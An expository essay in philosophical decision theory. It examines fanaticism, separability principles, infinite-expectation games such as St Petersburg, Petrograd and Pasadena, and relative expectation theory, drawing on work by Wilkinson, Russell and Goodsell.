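An additive theory of value does not settle how to choose under uncertainty. Suppose an agent values outcomes by the number of good lives in the whole world, x, but maximises the expectation of x/(x + 100), a utility function bounded above by 1. The agent can save 10 lives for certain or take a 5% chance of saving 1,000.

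| Good lives elsewhere | Save 10 for certain | 5% chance of saving 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.910 | 0.911 |

The agent saves the 10 if nobody exists elsewhere and gambles if 1,000 people do. Background wealth changed choices in the same way, because it was added to the utility function's input instead of its output.

To rule this out, one needs a principle about options as well as outcomes. Let X ⊕ Z be the option that combines the results of X and Z in each state. Two versions of the principle are:

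- *Separability for options*: X is at least as good as Y if and only if X ⊕ Z is at least as good as Y ⊕ Z, for any Z.
- *Separability for independent options*: the same holds whenever the value of Z is probabilistically independent of X and Y.

If Z is what happened in ancient Egypt, it will usually be independent of the results of a choice made today, so the weaker version covers most real cases.

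### From Egypt to tiny chances

Philosophers use *fanaticism* for the thesis that any certain good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough one. More exactly, for any value v and any probability ε above zero, there is some V such that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research that will almost certainly fail but might allow vast numbers of blissful lives in the far future.

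Expected value theory implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit. Wilkinson argues for fanaticism without assuming that theory, using only stochastic dominance and separability for independent options:

1. Compare saving one life for certain with a one-in-a-million chance of saving 15 million.
2. Suppose the value of ancient Egypt's history is very uncertain and independent of both options. Because independent noise can make the option with the higher mean dominant, the gamble combined with this history can dominate the certain life combined with it. A Laplace distribution that falls away by a factor of e for every million lives is wide enough.
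3. By dominance, the gamble is better when the history is included.
4. By separability for independent options, it is also better when the history is left out.

The same steps work for any ε and v, and for any two options with different finite expected values, so the argument yields nearly all of expected value theory. Someone who wants to be even slightly cautious about the number of lives saved has to reject one of the argument's two principles.

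The most common response is that the conclusion is harder to believe than the premises. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, treats fanaticism as an apparent counterexample to any theory that implies it. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Barrett accepts the warning about bias but still rejects fanaticism. The studies weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but they are not a reason to accept it.

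Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists bounded utilities and discounting small probabilities among the alternatives. The bounded utility function in the table makes the agent's choice depend on lives elsewhere. Ignoring tiny probabilities altogether violates dominance, because an extra one-in-a-billion chance of saving a life would then count for nothing.

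A third possibility is to require only that *known* background value leave choices unchanged. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, considers the utility function −2^(−n), where n is the number of happy lives. This function is exponential, like the one for which background wealth made no difference, so a known number of lives elsewhere never changes the ranking of options. When n is zero or more, utility stays between −1 and 0, so no prize is large enough to justify a gamble at every probability of winning, however small.

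The agent avoids fanaticism about gains but is fanatical about losses. If unhappy lives count as negative, ten of them have a utility of −1,024 and thirty have a utility of about −1.07 billion. A one-in-a-million risk of thirty unhappy lives then has an expected utility of about −1,075, which is worse than that of ten unhappy lives for certain. Russell proves more generally that ignoring known background value leads to fanaticism about gains, losses or both, given several other principles, including one that lets an agent set aside events in which its options are equally good.

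### When the background is infinite

In the *St Petersburg game*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice the previous one and half as likely, so each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Yet the chance of winning no more than 4 is three quarters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes.

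The proof that an agent can ignore v assumed that v has a finite expectation. Wilkinson suggests that a rational person may have to assign some probability, however small, to Queen Nefertiti having once played the St Petersburg game. If the game's prizes were good lives, the expected total value of the world is infinite whatever anyone does now. An agent that compared expected totals would then be indifferent between saving 1,000 people and saving nobody.

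Comparing totals also fails for the infinite games themselves. Mark Colyvan's *Petrograd game* pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands. It is clearly better, but both have the same infinite expected value.

Some games have no expected value, finite or infinite. In the *Pasadena game*, the prizes are 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on, with the same probabilities as before. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which sums to about 0.69 in this order but can sum to any number if the terms are reordered. If such a game is part of the background, the expected total of every option is undefined.

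### H and T

Infinite games also create a conflict between dominance and separability for options. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before the St Petersburg game begins. Option H pays the game's prize if this coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Option T does the reverse. Both options give the same chance of each prize, so they are equally good.

Now suppose that a second copy of H, using the same tosses, determines the number of good lives in a distant galaxy. Choosing H here gives H ⊕ H, which yields double the prize on heads and nothing on tails. Choosing T gives T ⊕ H, which yields a single prize either way.

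| Total value | Probability under H ⊕ H | Probability under T ⊕ H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The remaining rows also match, so the only difference is that T ⊕ H has an even chance of 2 where H ⊕ H has an even chance of 0. T ⊕ H therefore dominates, which means that adding the same background to two equally good options has made one better than the other.

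This could not happen with finite games. Suppose the game ends after ten tosses and pays nothing if none lands heads. T ⊕ H still has its extra 1 in 2 chance of winning 2, which is worth 1. But H ⊕ H now has an extra 1 in 2,048 chance of winning 2,048, which is also worth 1. Raising the limit on tosses makes this top prize larger and less likely, while its expected value stays at 1. Without a limit there is no top prize, so nothing offsets the advantage of T ⊕ H.

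Russell, building on a 2009 proof by Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues, shows that stochastic dominance and separability for options are inconsistent if all that matters is the number of happy lives. The result also holds for other theories of value on which a large enough improvement far away can make up for any loss nearby. A theory could deny that such improvements are always possible by limiting how much value each region can contain. If each galaxy can be worth at most 100 and a distant one is already worth 99, no improvement there can make up for a loss of 2 here. Such a theory can satisfy both principles and avoid fanaticism, but it is strange that there would be a limit to how much value a galaxy can contain.

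### What remains of the objection?

The inconsistency undermines an earlier argument for fanaticism by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, at least in the version that relies on separability for options. It goes as follows:

| | Probability 0.99 | Probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000,000 lives | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 100 lives |
| Egypt | 100 lives | 0 |
| X ⊕ Egypt | 1,000,100 lives | 0 |
| Y ⊕ Egypt | 100 lives | 100 lives |

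X dominates Y, so by separability X ⊕ Egypt is better than Y ⊕ Egypt. This means that a 99% chance of 1,000,100 lives is better than 100 lives for certain. Repeating the trade with a much larger prize each time leads from certainty down to a 1% chance, and smaller steps can reach any chosen probability.

Russell points out that the argument for fanaticism needs separability only for options with finitely many possible outcomes, and this restricted principle is consistent with dominance. But the reason for believing it, that distant events are irrelevant, supports the unrestricted principle equally well. Together with dominance and some modest assumptions, that principle implies that fanaticism is false.

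Goodsell (2020) similarly concludes that Parfit's Egyptology objection to average utilitarianism is indecisive. In the paper's example, God tosses a coin until it lands tails, then presses either a red or a blue button at random. A representative of Saturn has set the blue button to create 2ⁿ people on Saturn, where n is the number of tosses. You must set one of the buttons to create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. If their lives are good, you should choose red, because red and blue correspond to T ⊕ H and H ⊕ H respectively. The representative's choice is therefore relevant to yours, even though you cannot affect Saturn.

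The example shows that "distant events are never relevant" is too strong, but it does little to support average utilitarianism. The example requires infinite expectations and a chance event that determines outcomes on both planets, whereas average utilitarianism makes the Egyptians' welfare relevant even when it is known exactly and the choice is only whether to have one ordinary child.

Wilkinson's principle, separability for independent options, does not apply to the Saturn example or to H and T, because H is not independent of itself. Wilkinson defends accepting only this weaker principle in two ways. The first is that dominance and transitivity are more plausible than full separability, so we should keep only as much separability as they allow. The second is an argument that supports the weaker principle but not full separability. If the background is independent, then whatever it turns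 out to be, the agent faces the same two options with a constant added to every result. Since only differences in value matter, the agent should rank the options the same way whatever the constant is, and so should rank them that way before learning the constant.

This reasoning resembles the *sure-thing principle*, on which an option that is better whatever one learns is better now. But an unrestricted version of that principle leads to contradiction if games with infinite expected value are possible, as with two independent St Petersburg games. Whatever the first game pays, the amount is finite, so the second game is better. By the same reasoning, the first is better than the second. Wilkinson's argument avoids this because it requires the comparison to be the same, up to a constant, whatever one learns. In the St Petersburg case the comparison changes, because the second game is compared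 with a certain 2 if the first pays 2, and with a certain 4 if the first pays 4.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that adding a constant never matters. The agent with utility x/(x + 100) rejects this assumption, so the argument gives that agent no independent reason to change its mind.

### Comparing differences instead of totals

Colyvan proposed a way to choose between options with infinite expectations in 2008. Instead of averaging each option and then subtracting, the agent subtracts first. As Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, sets it out, the relative expected utility of act a over act b is:

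the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × (u(a, s) − u(b, s))

Under *relative expectation theory*, a is better than b if this sum is positive. The Petrograd game beats the St Petersburg game by 1, because it pays 1 more in every state.

The method also removes an infinite background. If z is the background value in some state, then:

(x + z) − (y + z) = x − y

The agent cancels z before taking any average, so z need not have a finite expectation. Saving 1,000 people is better than saving nobody by 1,000, whatever Nefertiti did. A quantity that is the same in each state under every act is therefore safe to add, even if its expectation is infinite or undefined. Having the same infinite expectation under every act is not enough, since the St Petersburg and Petrograd games both have infinite expectation.

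State-by-state subtraction cannot rank some pairs of options. H minus T pays the St Petersburg prizes on heads and the same prizes as losses on tails, so the sum contains infinite gains and infinite losses and has no definite value. Adding H to both options leaves this difference unchanged, so the method does not rank H ⊕ H and T ⊕ H either, although one dominates the other. The formula also requires that the acts do not change the probabilities of the states.

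Meacham's remedy lines up each option's results from worst to best and subtracts them in that order. H and T then match, while T ⊕ H beats H ⊕ H by 0.5 × 2 = 1. The remedy also covers acts that affect the odds. For example, a bet that wins or loses 2, with a two-thirds chance of winning, correctly beats a bet that wins or loses 1 with equal chance by 2/3.

### Goodsell's symmetry argument

Relative expectation theory could seem like a trick for getting the right answers. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, derives it from two more general principles:

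- Making every possible result better by the same amount, or stretching all the gaps between results by the same factor, does not change the ranking of gambles.
- Turning every gain into an equal loss, and every loss into an equal gain, reverses the ranking.

Both principles follow from expected utility theory when expectations are finite. Goodsell assumes that they also hold when expectations are infinite or undefined. This goes beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result, which only allows one to change the utility numbers assigned to the same outcomes. Goodsell's principles replace the outcomes with better or worse ones.

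Let G be any gamble, including the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a separate fair coin, and the agent gets G + 0.5 on heads and −G − 0.5 on tails. Reversing gains and losses leaves this combined gamble unchanged, because it only swaps the two sides of the coin. If the combined gamble were better than 0, its reverse would have to be worse than 0, but the two are the same gamble, so it is worth exactly 0.

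Adding 0.5 to every result gives the agent G + 1 on heads and −G on tails, which is worth 0.5 by the first principle. Without the extra 1, the agent would get G on heads and −G on tails, which is worth 0 by the same symmetry. An extra 1 with probability one half is therefore worth 0.5, even if G has an infinite expectation.

Goodsell extends this step to show that moving a bonus from one branch to another makes no difference if one adjusts its size for the branches' probabilities. Together with standard axioms, this yields Colyvan's rule whenever the difference between two options takes only finitely many values. A continuity assumption extends the rule to all differences with a finite expectation.

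The principles also give values to some games that have no expected utility. One game pays −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. If each prize is multiplied by its probability, the running total alternates between −1 and 0. But the game is equivalent to an even chance of getting −2 or playing the same game with its prizes doubled and their signs reversed. If its value is x, then x = 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−2x), so x = −0.5. With the continuity assumption, the Pasadena game is worth about 0.69, as several earlier proposals suggested.

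In Goodsell's version, one may pair the results of two options in any way that preserves each option's probabilities. H and T are therefore equally good, but T ⊕ H is better than H ⊕ H, so separability for options still fails. However, if the difference between X and Y has a finite expectation, an agent that follows the rule can ignore any background, even one that is infinite and correlated with its choice. The background can matter for H and T because their difference has no finite expectation.

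### What the repair costs

Goodsell's derivation assumes that any two gambles are comparable, meaning that one is better or they are equally good. Luc Lauwers proved in 2016 that nobody can explicitly construct such a ranking if utilities are unbounded and an independence axiom holds. Goodsell proves that a ranking with all the required properties exists, but the proof does not specify one. Even without an explicit ranking, the rule gives definite answers in many cases.

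The theory also includes fanaticism. Since utility has no upper limit, the St Petersburg game is, by dominance, better than any finite prize, and therefore better than each of its own possible results. A player who won 1,024 would give up the prize to play again, and would know before the first toss that they would do the same after any win.

Russell connects this with the value of information. It seems that one option is not better than another now if it would not be better whatever the agent learned. Wilkinson relied on this principle in an earlier argument for fanaticism, but Russell proves that the principle and dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. Suppose a Petrograd game and a St Petersburg game use different coins. The Petrograd game dominates, but once the agent learns the Petrograd game's payoff, the unplayed St Petersburg game looks better.

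One could also deny that options with the same probabilities of the same results are equally good, as Seidenfeld and colleagues do. H and T would no longer have to tie, which removes the conflict with separability. But Russell objects that, on this view, it would matter morally which coins someone used to decide how many people live.

A bounded utility function removes the infinite expectations and the need for the repair. But if it applies to the total value of the world, the agent's choice between saving 10 people and gambling on saving 1,000 can again depend on lives elsewhere.
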